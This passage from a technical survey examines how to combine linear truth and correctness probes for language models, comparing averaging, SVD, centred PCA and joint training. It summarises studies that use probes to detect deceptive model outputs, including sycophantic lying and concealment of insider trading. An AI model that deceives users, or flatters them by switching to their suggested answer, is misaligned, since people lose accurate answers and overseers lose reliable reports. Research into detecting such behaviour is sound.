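Centred PCA first replaces every $w_k$ with $w_k-\bar w$ and then follows the same steps, with the total squared length of the centred rows in place of $K$. One identity relates all three methods:

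$$\frac{1}{K}W^{\top}W=\bar w\,\bar w^{\top}+\mathrm{Cov}(W).$$

SVD applied to the uncentered probe directions captures both their mean and the disagreement among them, whereas PCA subtracts the mean first and so captures only the disagreement.

Suppose, as in the first section, that $w_k=a\,t+r_k$, where $t$ is the shared truth direction and $r_k$ is the remainder for task $k$. The mean estimates $t$ if the remainders cancel out. SVD estimates $t$ if $t$ accounts for more squared length than any direction among the remainders. PCA returns the direction along which the probes differ most, which would be $t$ only if some probes contained much more of it than others, or pointed the wrong way.

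Covariance weighting changes little in this procedure. The entries of $G$ become covariance-weighted cosines, so there is no need to compute $\Sigma^{1/2}$, and applying the coefficients $u_k$ to the original weight vectors gives a probe for ordinary activations:

$$w_{\text{shared}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\,\frac{w_k}{\sqrt{w_k^{\top}\Sigma w_k}}.$$

The probe still needs a constant $b$ to make yes-or-no predictions, though not to compute AUROC. For difference-in-means probes, *Truth is Universal* fitted a logistic regression to the one-dimensional scores to get this constant, and the same method works here.

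### What centring does

A constructed example with four probes shows how much depends on subtracting the mean. All four lie in a plane whose horizontal axis is truth and whose vertical axis is question difficulty. Two probes are at $(0.8,0.6)$ and two at $(0.8,-0.6)$, perhaps because hard items are mostly true in two of the datasets and mostly false in the others. Then

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}2.56&0\\0&1.44\end{pmatrix}.$$

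The total squared length is 4, and SVD returns truth first, with 64% of it, and difficulty second, with 36%. The mean is $(0.8,0)$, which also lies on the truth axis. Subtracting it leaves two rows of $(0,0.6)$ and two of $(0,-0.6)$, so centred PCA returns difficulty with 100% of the variance. Most PCA software subtracts the mean by default, and a researcher who used it here could easily mistake this single component for truth.

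Centring does no harm when the signs of the probes are arbitrary. Reversing one probe of each kind gives the rows $(0.8,0.6)$, $(-0.8,-0.6)$, $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$. Their mean is zero, so averaging gives no direction. Centring changes nothing, so PCA and SVD both return the truth direction, which accounts for 64% of the variance. With many probes of random signs, the mean would be small rather than zero, and PCA would still approximately recover the common axis.

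The table gives the angle between the truth axis and the direction that each method returns, for these two cases and two others.

| Four constructed probes | Mean | SVD | Centred PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lean towards difficulty, two away from it | 0° | 0° | 90° |
| The same, with one probe reversed | 37° | 0° | 24° |
| The same, with one probe of each kind reversed | none | 0° | 0° |
| Three lean towards difficulty, one away from it | 21° | 30° | 90° |

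In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets. Averaging probes for the two datasets would cancel most of what they share, while SVD would keep it. But the SVD direction would score false statements above true ones in one of the datasets, so it would be a common axis but not yet a usable truth probe.

In the last row of the table, the mean is closer to truth than SVD is. Squaring gives extra influence to whatever most of the probes have in common, including a shortcut that three out of four share. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which looks for hidden traits that one model picks up from another model's output, uses a variant of the mean that favours consistency. Applied to probes, it would be

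$$\tilde u=S^{-1}\bar w,$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the vectors across datasets. The division shrinks directions in which datasets disagree, even if their average there is large. With fewer probes than activation entries $S$ has no inverse, so one has to add a small constant to its diagonal. In the example with three probes leaning one way, adding 0.1 gives a direction only 6 degrees from truth. This depends on the one dissenting probe. If all four leaned towards difficulty equally, every entry of $S$ would be zero, and the method would return the same mixture of truth and difficulty as the plain mean.

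### When the probes barely resemble each other

As the first section showed, low cosines like those of Azizian and colleagues do not rule out a common direction. A second constructed example shows what SVD returns in such a case. Take 20 probes, all with cosines of 0.1 to one another, and suppose that this resemblance comes entirely from a shared direction $t$ while the remainders are mutually orthogonal. Each probe then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ with $t$. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ is $1+19\times0.1=2.9$, so the first SVD component holds $2.9/20=14.5\%$ of the squared length, and each of the other 19 holds 4.5%. Because all the probes are equally related, the component coincides with the mean, and its cosine with $t$ is

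$$\sqrt{\frac{K a^2}{1+(K-1)a^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{20\times0.1}{2.9}}\approx0.83.$$

Combining 20 poor estimates has produced a fairly good one, although the component explains only about a seventh of the total. Centred PCA would not find a common direction here, because subtracting the mean leaves 19 components that each explain 5.3% of the remaining variance.

The formula is a special case of a result in *Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?* (2025), which studies how to estimate one direction from several noisy datasets. One of its methods takes the top singular vector of each dataset, stacks these vectors and runs SVD again. When the datasets are large and independent, the estimates have only the true direction in common, as in the example. For truth probes this is an assumption, and it fails if the datasets share a template or shortcut.

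SVD has an advantage over the mean when some probes align with $t$ more strongly than others. Suppose that ten of the 20 probes have a cosine of 0.5 with $t$ and the other ten only 0.1. The strong probes resemble each other more, so SVD gives them larger coefficients, and its leading component has a cosine of 0.88 with $t$, compared with 0.82 for the plain mean. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) summarises a related finding from the same theory, that running a single SVD on all the datasets together is best when noisier datasets get suitably lower weights, but can do worse than combining separate estimates without such weights. The right weights are not known in advance, and a probe's accuracy on its own task is an unreliable substitute because an accurate probe may rely mostly on something peculiar to that task.

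Whether 14.5% is impressive depends on what unrelated vectors would give. For $K$ random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, a standard approximation for the leading share is

$$\frac{\left(1+\sqrt{K/d}\right)^2}{K}.$$

With 20 vectors, this comes to about 5.7% in 4,096 dimensions, but about 10.5% if only 100 dimensions matter (a slight overestimate for so few vectors). The higher baseline is more realistic under covariance weighting because, as the previous section explained, the variance of activations can be concentrated in about 100 dimensions. More tasks would help distinguish the common direction from chance. With 50 probes and the same cosines, the common direction would hold 11.8%, compared with about 5.8% for random vectors in 100 dimensions.

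If the orientation of the probes can be trusted, the mean gives a more sensitive test than SVD. Its squared length equals the average of all the entries of $G$, which is 0.145 in the example. For 20 random vectors in 100 dimensions, it would average 0.05, with a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The test is more sensitive because the mean involves no search, whereas SVD picks the best-fitting direction and so finds some apparent structure even in noise. The signs of the SVD coefficients provide similar evidence, since all 20 would agree by chance only about once in 500,000 times.

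### How many components to keep

Formulas for random vectors assume that noise is equally likely in every direction, which isn't true of probe weights. If the labels contain no information, a difference in means is still nonzero, and over repeated draws it varies most along the directions in which the activations vary most. LDA multiplies this noise by $\Sigma^{-1}$, so its weights vary most where the activations vary least. A penalty changes the pattern again. The dependable baseline therefore comes from shuffling the labels within each task, refitting every probe with the same recipe (including any search for the best penalty), repeating the conversions and decomposing the resulting matrix. A few hundred repetitions show how large the leading component's share tends to be when the labels are shuffled. If the share from the real labels is above 95% of these values, it is unlikely to be due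 to chance.

For the second component, the comparison should use its share of what remains after removing the first. A strong first component leaves less for the rest, so comparing shares of the total would make a real second component look too weak. Because shuffling destroys every relation between activations and labels, a component that passes may represent anything that predicts the labels, including difficulty.

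A baseline that flips the signs of random rows takes less compute but doesn't work for SVD or PCA. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) used it to test PCA on differences between activations from deceptive and honest texts in four models. The paper compared the components with those from 1,000 sign-flipped versions, and none exceeded the 95th percentile in any model. None did when each type of deception was tested separately either, even though the first component held 86.7% of the variance for one type. The paper concludes that the useful information is spread over many features that are individually too weak to detect.

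The test was almost bound to give this result, because flipping the sign of a row leaves $W^{\top}W$ unchanged, so for SVD the flipped and original matrices have identical singular values. PCA first subtracts the mean, which removes more from the original rows than from the flipped rows, whose mean is near zero. The original will therefore almost always come out slightly below the flipped versions, and the paper's ratios of 0.998 and 0.989 fit this explanation. Sign flips are a good baseline for the length of the mean, which they do change.

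A component can pass a test against noise and still belong to only some of the tasks. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that a language model uses in every task while it generates text, and their procedure carries over well to probes. They took the same number of activations from each task, subtracted each task's own mean and ran one PCA on the combined set. They called a component shared only if it accounted for at least 0.1% of the variance in every task. Almost no components qualified when they permuted or scrambled the activations within tasks. For unit-length probes, the equivalent measure is the squared loading $(w_k\cdot v_j)^2$, the fraction of probe $k$'s squared length along component $j$. A component with one loading of 0.9 and the rest near zero describes a single task, even if its share of the total is large.

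Near-duplicate datasets easily produce such components. In another constructed example, 16 tasks have pairwise cosines of 0.1, as before, but one of them enters the matrix three times. The leading SVD component now has a cosine of 0.90 with the copied probe and only 0.61 with the common direction. Keeping a single copy raises the cosine with the common direction to 0.80. The problem is visible in the loadings, where the copied probe has a squared loading of 0.81 and each of the other 15 has about 0.07. The mean is much less affected, and its cosine with the common direction is 0.77 with all three copies present.

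Probes with different names can be near-duplicates. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes for Gemma-2-9B-IT with 16 different prompts, each based on one kind of deception, and correlated their scores on the same texts. The probes fell into five clusters. One cluster included evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.97. Stacking all 16 probes would count nearly the same direction several times. Averaging within clusters before the decomposition prevents this, but a shared truth direction would also produce truth probes that correlate at 0.9 across very different tasks. It therefore seems safer to merge probes only when their datasets also share a source, a template or a topic.

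*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gave each domain equal weight in a different way. It stacked 288 activation differences per domain (12 prompt pairs at 24 layers) and kept the top four singular vectors of each stack. It then ran SVD on the resulting 16 vectors from four domains to obtain eight shared directions. Every domain contributes four unit vectors, regardless of how much data it has. However, a domain's fourth direction counts as much as its first, even though it may be mostly noise. The paper chose how many directions to keep at each step before running the analysis, which avoids selecting the numbers that give the best result.

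Resampling the tasks tests whether the result depends on a few of them. The usual bootstrap is a poor choice for SVD because it draws tasks with replacement, which creates exact duplicates. Drawing 20 times from 20 tasks gives about 13 distinct tasks on average. Randomly splitting the tasks into halves or leaving out one task at a time avoids the duplicates. The directions from two halves need not agree closely. In the example with 20 probes and cosines of 0.1, the means of the two halves would have a cosine of only 0.53 with each other, even though each has a cosine of 0.73 with the common direction.

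One can also judge components by how well they classify. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) rebuilt a matrix of linear probes from its leading SVD components and measured the rebuilt probes' accuracy, which was 85% with 80 components and 99% with 120. For truth probes, one can rebuild each probe from the first one, two or three components and measure its AUROC on held-out items from its own task. If the first component alone nearly matches the original probes' AUROC on most tasks, the others may be unnecessary even when they account for most of the probes' squared length.

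Keeping only the first component can be a mistake, because components are ordered only by how much variation they capture. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) shows this for PCA on the activation differences between the two answers to a yes-no question. For sentences about cities, the first component classified 99% correctly when the activations came from the answer token. At the full stop after it, the first component was at chance (51%) and the second reached 97%. For comparisons of numbers, the best component at the full stop was the fourth, at 94%. The problem may be milder for probe weights, because training on labels has already filtered them, but checking the first five components takes little work.

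### Published decompositions

Few published studies decompose the weights of trained truth probes. Most studies that compare several truth probes report a table of their cosine similarities or test each probe on the others' tasks. Ying and colleagues separate general from domain-specific directions by erasing information from the activations, without decomposing probe weights.

*Truth is Universal* comes closest for language models, although it presents its analysis as PCA on activations. It used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and six topics, among them cities, chemical elements and the home countries of inventors. After the centring and averaging mentioned in the first section, each topic has one average for its true statements and one for its false statements. With equal numbers of both, these are

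$$\tilde\mu_i^{+}=\tfrac12\left(\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i^{-}\right),\qquad \tilde\mu_i^{-}=-\tilde\mu_i^{+}.$$

The twelve rows are therefore six difference-in-means vectors and their negatives, at half length. Their overall mean is zero, so centring has no effect and the PCA is the same as an uncentred SVD of the six difference-in-means probes. For affirmative statements, the first component explains 60% of the variance, which here means 60% of the probes' total squared length. Six perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 16.7%. If the six probes had equal lengths and every pair had the same cosine, a 60% share would require a cosine of 0.52, so the probes for these topics point in fairly similar directions.

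The same analysis with negated statements gives a real case similar to the four-probe example. The paper models activations with a general direction $t_G$, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement, and a polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. A difference-in-means probe then lies along $t_G+t_P$ for an affirmative dataset and along $t_G-t_P$ for a negated one. The first two components explain more than 60% of the variance and have cosines of 0.98 with $t_G$ and 0.97 with $t_P$, respectively. Subtracting the mean of the twelve difference vectors would have removed $t_G$ and made $t_P$ the first component.

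The paper estimates $t_G$ by least squares from a balanced set, which amounts to averaging the difference-in-means vectors and halving the result. The cosine of 0.98 therefore shows that SVD and averaging give nearly the same direction on this data. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no noticeable third component, though the paper judges this from explained variance without a shuffled-label baseline. True and false city sentences remained separable after both directions were removed, so at least one topic has a sizeable component of its own outside them. All the statements are simple factual claims labelled by whether they are true, so the result offers little guidance on answer correctness.

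Shares of explained variance are comparable only between matrices built with the same recipe, so there is no reason to expect 60% from probes fitted by logistic regression. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four values, such as accuracy and social justice, and 1,255 questions about climate policy. Logistic probes that detect whether a question involves a value had cosines below 0.20 with each other. Activation differences between prompts that emphasise a value and neutral prompts had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. By the formulas above, the leading SVD component would hold at most 40% of the squared length for the logistic probes and at least 77% for the differences. The two recipes also measure somewhat different things, since the differences include any effect that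 all value-laden prompts have on the model. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* attributes a similar contrast to such a common effect of modified prompts.

SVD on probe weights has some precedent outside language models. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) applies it to the weight matrix of a single linear probe on a vision transformer, a network that processes images. The matrix has one row for each of the probe's outputs. The paper then projects the image features onto the SVD directions and passes the projected features to the original probe without retraining it. It also compares the directions across several random initialisations to check that they don't merely reflect the starting point of the optimisation.

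*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) contains the most detailed published PCA of probe weights that includes answer correctness. The model is a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its internal state, not a language model. For Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang compared four of the probes they had trained on each cell's activation. One detects whether the cell's digit is correct, and the others detect whether it repeats in its row, its column or its 3-by-3 box. They scaled the four weight vectors to length 1 and ran centred PCA. The first component explained 93–97% of the variance, compared with 35.9% for four random directions.

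The reported 95.4% is weak evidence for one shared axis, because centring makes a high figure almost automatic for these probes. The three repetition probes are near-duplicates, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Subtracting the mean leaves practically nothing but the difference between this cluster and the correctness probe, and the difference between two points always lies on one line. At the final step, the repetition probes have an average cosine of 0.953 with one another and −0.330 with the correctness probe, which is enough to reproduce the 95.4%. Replacing −0.330 with 0, as if correctness had nothing to do with repetition, still gives 94%. SVD without centring would give 77%. The cosine of −0.330 is better evidence that correctness and repetition are related. It is far outside the ±0.035 typical of random directions, and a negative sign is expected because a repeated digit is usually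 wrong.

The shares were lower on other puzzles, where the probes had less in common. The first component explained about 25% for nine probes on mazes, compared with 14.9% for random directions. For six probes on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, it explained between 37% and 52%, and it took four components to reach 90%.

The maze probes also show why it is worth refitting probes before any decomposition. Five of the nine were 78–85% accurate in one part of the network, yet their weight vectors from different random seeds had average cosines of only 0.02 to 0.19. Such vectors contribute mostly noise when stacked, despite the probes' accuracy. The Sudoku vectors were more stable, but changing the seed altered them more than changing the kind of repetition. Probes for the same property with different seeds had a cosine of about 0.71, while probes for different kinds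 of repetition with the same seed had one of about 0.95. Part of the agreement within a seed may come from shared training cells or starting weights. Fitting each probe several times with different seeds and samples, and averaging the results before stacking, would reduce both problems.

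## Training one probe on all tasks instead of combining separate probes

The main alternative to combining weight vectors is to combine the training data and fit a single probe. For logistic regression, this joint probe minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\log\left(1+e^{-y_{ki}(w\cdot h_{ki}+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where task $k$ has $n_k$ examples and $c_k$ sets how much the task counts. Simply mixing all $N$ examples amounts to $c_k=n_k/N$, while $c_k=1/K$ gives every task the same influence.

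For difference-in-means probes the two approaches nearly coincide. If each task has as many true as false items, the probe from the mixed data is

$$w=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\left(\mu_k^+-\mu_k^-\right),$$

which is the average of the separate probes, weighted by dataset size. The choice matters more for fitted probes such as logistic regression and LDA, and for datasets with unequal proportions of true items.

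### When to pool the data and when to pool the weights

Pooling the data works better when a misleading feature matches the label in some tasks but not in others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes examples where the correct answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe fitted to them cannot separate the two. At layer 32, probes fitted to a mixture of examples, in which the two answers sometimes differ, pointed 57 degrees away from those probes (a cosine of about 0.55).

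A constructed example shows why pooling the tasks helps. One feature is 1 for true items and −1 for false ones in both task A and task B. A second feature matches it in task A but is randomly 1 or −1 in task B, and both features have added noise of variance 0.1. Averaging the two tasks' LDA probes, each scaled to length 1, gives a direction 22.5 degrees away from the first feature. LDA on the pooled data is only about 3 degrees away, because the second feature has the wrong sign in many task B examples, which the separate task A probe isn't trained on.

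Pooling does not remove such features completely. *GRADE* (2026), which predicts when AI agents will fail at a task, points out that a feature useful in one training corpus and uninformative in four others can keep a positive coefficient. The other four corpora only make the coefficient smaller.

Unequal dataset sizes favour pooling the weights, or at least setting $c_k=1/K$. If a researcher mixes 10,000 trivia questions with 500 puzzles, trivia accounts for 95% of the loss, and the joint probe is close to a trivia probe. Unequal proportions of true items cause a different problem. Take two datasets of the same size, one with 75% true items and the other with 25%. The pooled difference in means is then

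$$\mu^+-\mu^-=\tfrac12(\Delta_A+\Delta_B)+\tfrac12(m_A-m_B),$$

where $\Delta$ is each task's own difference between class means and $m$ is the midpoint between them. The last term has nothing to do with truth. It helps the probe recognise which dataset an item came from, and this predicts the label because the first dataset has more true items. Answer-correctness data are prone to this, since a model answers some datasets far better than others. Sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers within every task removes the term.

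Ordinary cross-validation will not reveal the problem, because it trains and tests on items from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that it overstated how well classifiers that detect malicious prompts perform on new datasets, by 8 to 16 percentage points across four language models. A classifier could also identify which dataset an activation came from 89% of the time. Testing a joint truth probe therefore requires holding out a whole dataset, or preferably every dataset of one type.

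Researchers who cannot pool the data from every task may have to combine separate probes instead of training a joint one. Averaging probes or running SVD requires only one vector per task, along with its layer and preprocessing, so groups can contribute probes trained on data they cannot share. They can also add a task without refitting the other probes. Separate vectors have loadings on the shared direction, whereas a joint probe's single vector doesn't show which tasks shaped it.

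### More than 40 datasets in one probe

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* is the best-known early test of joint training. Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained on 41 datasets and tested on the other eight, which came from three kinds of task excluded from training: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation. Their main model was LLaMA2-7b-chat. They recorded its activations on texts that already included a correct or incorrect answer, so the labels do not indicate whether the model's own answers were correct.

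A logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA had 82.3% accuracy on new TruthfulQA items but only 54.4% on the other eight datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Joint training raised accuracy on those eight datasets to 69.2%, and the difference-in-means version reached 70.5%. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 64.8%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data gave 77.7%, so training could extract more than the linear probe did.

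Adding tasks generally improved transfer. Adding examples made little difference, with ten per dataset giving about the same accuracy as 800. This fits the previous section's example with pairwise cosines of 0.1, since new tasks, unlike more examples of an old task, help the remainders cancel.

For half of the test datasets, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false answers or summaries, while the true ones came from the original data, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising machine-written text. This may explain why logistic accuracy on one summarisation dataset rose from 64.0% to 90.2% when they added the test datasets' own training examples. But SciQ, a set of science questions, comes with its own false answers, and the difference-in-means probe still reached 82.6% on it without any training on SciQ.

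The study also gives limited support for finding a single direction at a single layer, because the probe's input combined the outputs of selected attention heads, components that move information between tokens, from several layers. Probes on ordinary layer activations did at least 3 points worse. The study is good evidence that some signal of correctness carries over to new tasks, but with accuracy of about 70%, much of the signal may not.

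Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained larger gains from joint training in *The Confidence Manifold*, which used newer models and again supplied the answers. They tested probes on science questions, common-sense questions and fact-checking claims. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models. Training jointly on datasets other than the one being tested raised these averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. In Qwen2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.91.

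Cho and colleagues say the original probes failed because they pointed in the wrong direction, not because the models lacked a truth signal. On HaluEval, a dataset of model errors, the TruthfulQA probes scored below chance, at 0.18–0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.08. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of their transfer average because its format is so different, so the average overstates how well the probes would transfer to an arbitrary new dataset. Three GPT-2 models gained at most 5.2 points, but all three were small and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show which of these properties matters. TruthfulQA is also an unusual source because its questions are designed to elicit misconceptions. Some of the gain may come from training on more typical questions rather than from training on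 several datasets.

Some tasks may require the opposite direction. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, a direction from ARC, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on history questions by 13.5 to 22.4 points. But it lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points in all three models on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. HellaSwag was also among the harder test sets for Liu and colleagues' joint probes, which reached 59.5% accuracy with difference in means and 64.4% with logistic regression. Joint training seems to have overcome some of the conflict between tasks, though the two experiments used different models.

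### The evidence for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion, but they studied answer correctness. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for the general-knowledge datasets transferred to one another, while those for biology and arithmetic mostly did not. Probe pairs with higher cosines transferred better, although the correlation was only moderate (0.59). The covariance-weighted cosine shows that an ordinary cosine can miss much of the agreement between two probes.

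Their sparse probes looked even more distinct. These probes replace the penalty on squared length with

$$\lambda_1\sum_j |w_j|,$$

which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The sparse probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, but most pairs of tasks had less than 15% of their nonzero coefficients in common. Related tasks such as two trivia datasets shared more than 30%. This does tell us that the probes used different entries, but if several entries carry the same information, the penalty will keep a few of them and discard the rest, and small differences in the data can decide which. Two sparse probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the task is the same.

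Training on several tasks did not solve the transfer problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a joint probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. They then built a probe for the seventh task as a weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes. Even with weights chosen using the seventh task's labels, it did worse than the probe trained directly on that task. They also replaced the linear joint probe with 16 small neural networks and a gate that selects which to use for each activation. This mixture did no better on the seventh task than the linear joint probe, even when they chose its settings using that task's data.

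Separate probes can point in quite different directions even when all the tasks share a truth feature, so these results do not require Azizian and colleagues' conclusion that models have several "geometries of truth" with little in common. In a constructed example with five tasks, the shared truth feature, $g$, equals 1 for true items and −1 for false ones in every task. Each task also has a second feature of its own, which is twice as strong as $g$ in that task and pure noise in the other four. Independent noise of variance 1 is added to all six features. The five separate LDA probes have pairwise cosines of only 0.2, and the AUROCs for one of the tasks are as follows.

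| Training data | AUROC on the task |
|---|---|
| The task itself | over 0.99 |
| One other task | 0.74 |
| The four other tasks together | 0.84 |
| All five tasks together | 0.97 |

Restricting the probe to weighted sums of the other four probes also gives at most 0.84. The left-out task has a strong feature that a probe can't learn from the other tasks, which is enough to cause the shortfall. A more flexible probe wouldn't help, because that feature isn't in its training data.

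Azizian and colleagues found that a joint probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each task's own probe. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal, arguing that overlapping probes would interfere destructively when added. But overlap need not be destructive, since adding seven identical vectors leaves the direction unchanged. In the earlier example, the joint probe and the average of the separate probes have exactly the same direction despite the shared feature.

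In the experiments, even with six tasks to learn from, none of the methods removed the need for labelled examples from the seventh. On new tasks, ordinary probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in a fifth of cases. A cautious threshold designed for multiple tasks reduced that average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of right answers.

Other work on answer correctness has also had mixed results. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict from a trivia question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. These probes stayed near chance on GSM8K, which contains arithmetic word problems, no matter how many trivia questions they were trained on. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on trivia and GSM8K together. These probes were often the best or second best on related datasets, but not consistently on MMLU, which contains exam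 questions on a broad range of subjects, or GPQA, which contains difficult science questions.

How well a probe transfers to new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a separate correctness probe on each of three datasets, for each of three models, and measured how far each probe outperformed always guessing the more common label. The Llama probes retained 81% of this margin on new datasets. For the Gemma and Qwen probes, the average margin became negative, so guessing would have been better. A study of one model therefore could not show how general correctness directions are.

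### Pairwise failure with a successful joint probe

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute can be right, because a model can contain general and specific truth directions at the same time. Their five types of truth were:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle;
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as the transitivity of implication;
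- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*;
- ethical, such as whether an action was wrong.

Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements for each of the first four types, and the researchers filtered them by hand. The ethical items came from an existing dataset.

They added two kinds of lying that separate truth from features that usually accompany it. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a science question without any context, then asked it again after a user with impressive credentials had suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that answer as a lie. Each lie had a control with the same question and user biography, in which the user suggested the model's original answer and the model gave it.

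For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's request, so they counted true statements as lies. They also included existing tests in which a model has a motive to deceive, such as by concealing insider trading.

Probes trained on any one of the five truth types worked well on the other four but were close to chance on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. However, a single linear probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but pairwise training fails to find it.

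The inference is sound for the five truth types, where even a probe trained only on definitions can classify empirical statements. It is weaker for the two kinds of lying, because the joint probe was trained on examples of both. The five-task example shows the problem if we remove the shared feature $g$, so that the tasks have nothing in common. A probe trained on any one task is then at chance on the others, but a joint probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on all five, and 0.99 if the task-specific features are twice as strong. The joint probe adds up five unrelated signals, each of which is harmless noise in the other tasks. It would be at chance on a sixth task with its own feature.

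A joint probe can therefore perform well across tasks even if there is no general feature for it to detect. Success on a domain left out of training is evidence against this explanation, so the experiments of Liu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues are more informative here than a joint probe trained on everything. The inverted labels make a single feature for truth still less likely. One direction has to score true statements higher in most of the datasets and false statements higher in the expectation-inverted one. It might represent compliance with the situation's norms, or combine truth with a signal for the unusual prompt, but it can't simply represent whether a statement is true.

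Sycophancy may still share some mechanisms with other kinds of lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a reply to Ying and colleagues, compared the attention heads most involved in each. Across twelve models, 40–87% of the heads overlapped, and the two directions had cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 within the 20 most important shared heads. In a Gemma model, probes for one also transferred to the other with an AUROC of 0.83 after the researchers restricted them to a small shared subspace. On this account, probes that use the full activation also fit task-specific features, which hide the shared part. The cosines are still well below 1, so the truth and sycophancy directions overlap but are not identical.

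Ying and colleagues' results also suggest that how much two tasks share depends on more than the tasks themselves. Before chat training, probes for definitional, logical, empirical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70B and the 8B Llama model. After chat training, the AUROC was 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model.

### Removing directions one at a time

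Ying and colleagues developed Stratified INLP to separate general from specific directions. The procedure, named after the older method of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it used.

1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result $v$.
2. Remove this direction from every activation by computing $h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$.
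3. Train another joint probe on the changed activations, remove its direction too, and repeat. The directions found this way are perpendicular to one another and count as general.
4. Do the same for groups of related domains, removing directions that only some domains share.
5. Train a separate probe for each domain on what is left, again removing each direction before looking for the next. These directions count as specific.

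The first general direction correctly classified from 85% of items (logical truth) to 100% (insider trading), and the next few were also accurate in every domain. After the removals, each domain's probe was still accurate on that domain but mostly near chance on the others. The paper is inconsistent about how many directions were removed before this last stage. The main text lists 14, while the appendix gives 21 in one place and counts that add up to 22 in another.

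The remaining directions didn't transfer partly because the procedure keeps removing shared information until little is left. The more interesting result is that each domain could still be classified from what remained. That remaining information could reflect a quirk of how Gemini turned true statements into false ones, rather than a special kind of truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may contain such features.

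The number of general directions also doesn't equal the number of general truth signals, because each new probe may detect the same difference between true and false through different entries, as with the repeated CCS probes. Removing the joint difference in means first would give a cleaner count. If every domain has equal weight, the domains' average differences between true and false items along any direction perpendicular to that vector must add up to zero, so true items can't score higher on average in every domain.

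### Selective erasure and steering

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that only some domains share. They used LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible while removing everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. They erased one domain's truth label from the activations, then retrained a probe on each domain and tested it on all the others.

Probes for the erased domain fell to chance, as intended, while other domains remained classifiable when probes were trained on their own data. Transfer between those other domains failed for some pairs and persisted for others. This pattern is hard to explain with one truth direction shared by all domains, since erasing it for one domain should have made the others unclassifiable too. Fully separate directions explain it no better, since erasing one should not have affected transfer between the others.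 However, a domain can fairly easily remain classifiable, because erasing a label with two values takes only one dimension and the domain's true and false items may also differ along another.

To quantify the overlap, they divided activation space into hypothetical subspaces, one for every possible group of domains, and looked for a small set of subspaces that would reproduce the transfer results before and after erasure. The fit assigned most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. This supports the idea that domains overlap partially, with different groups sharing different subspaces. However, the fit assumes that transfer performance is the sum of shared capacities, and it penalises solutions with many subspaces.

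They then tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B they added a multiple of each direction at layer 15 and presented 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. For every question they measured

$$\log P(\text{correct answer})-\log P(\text{wrong answer of the same type}),$$

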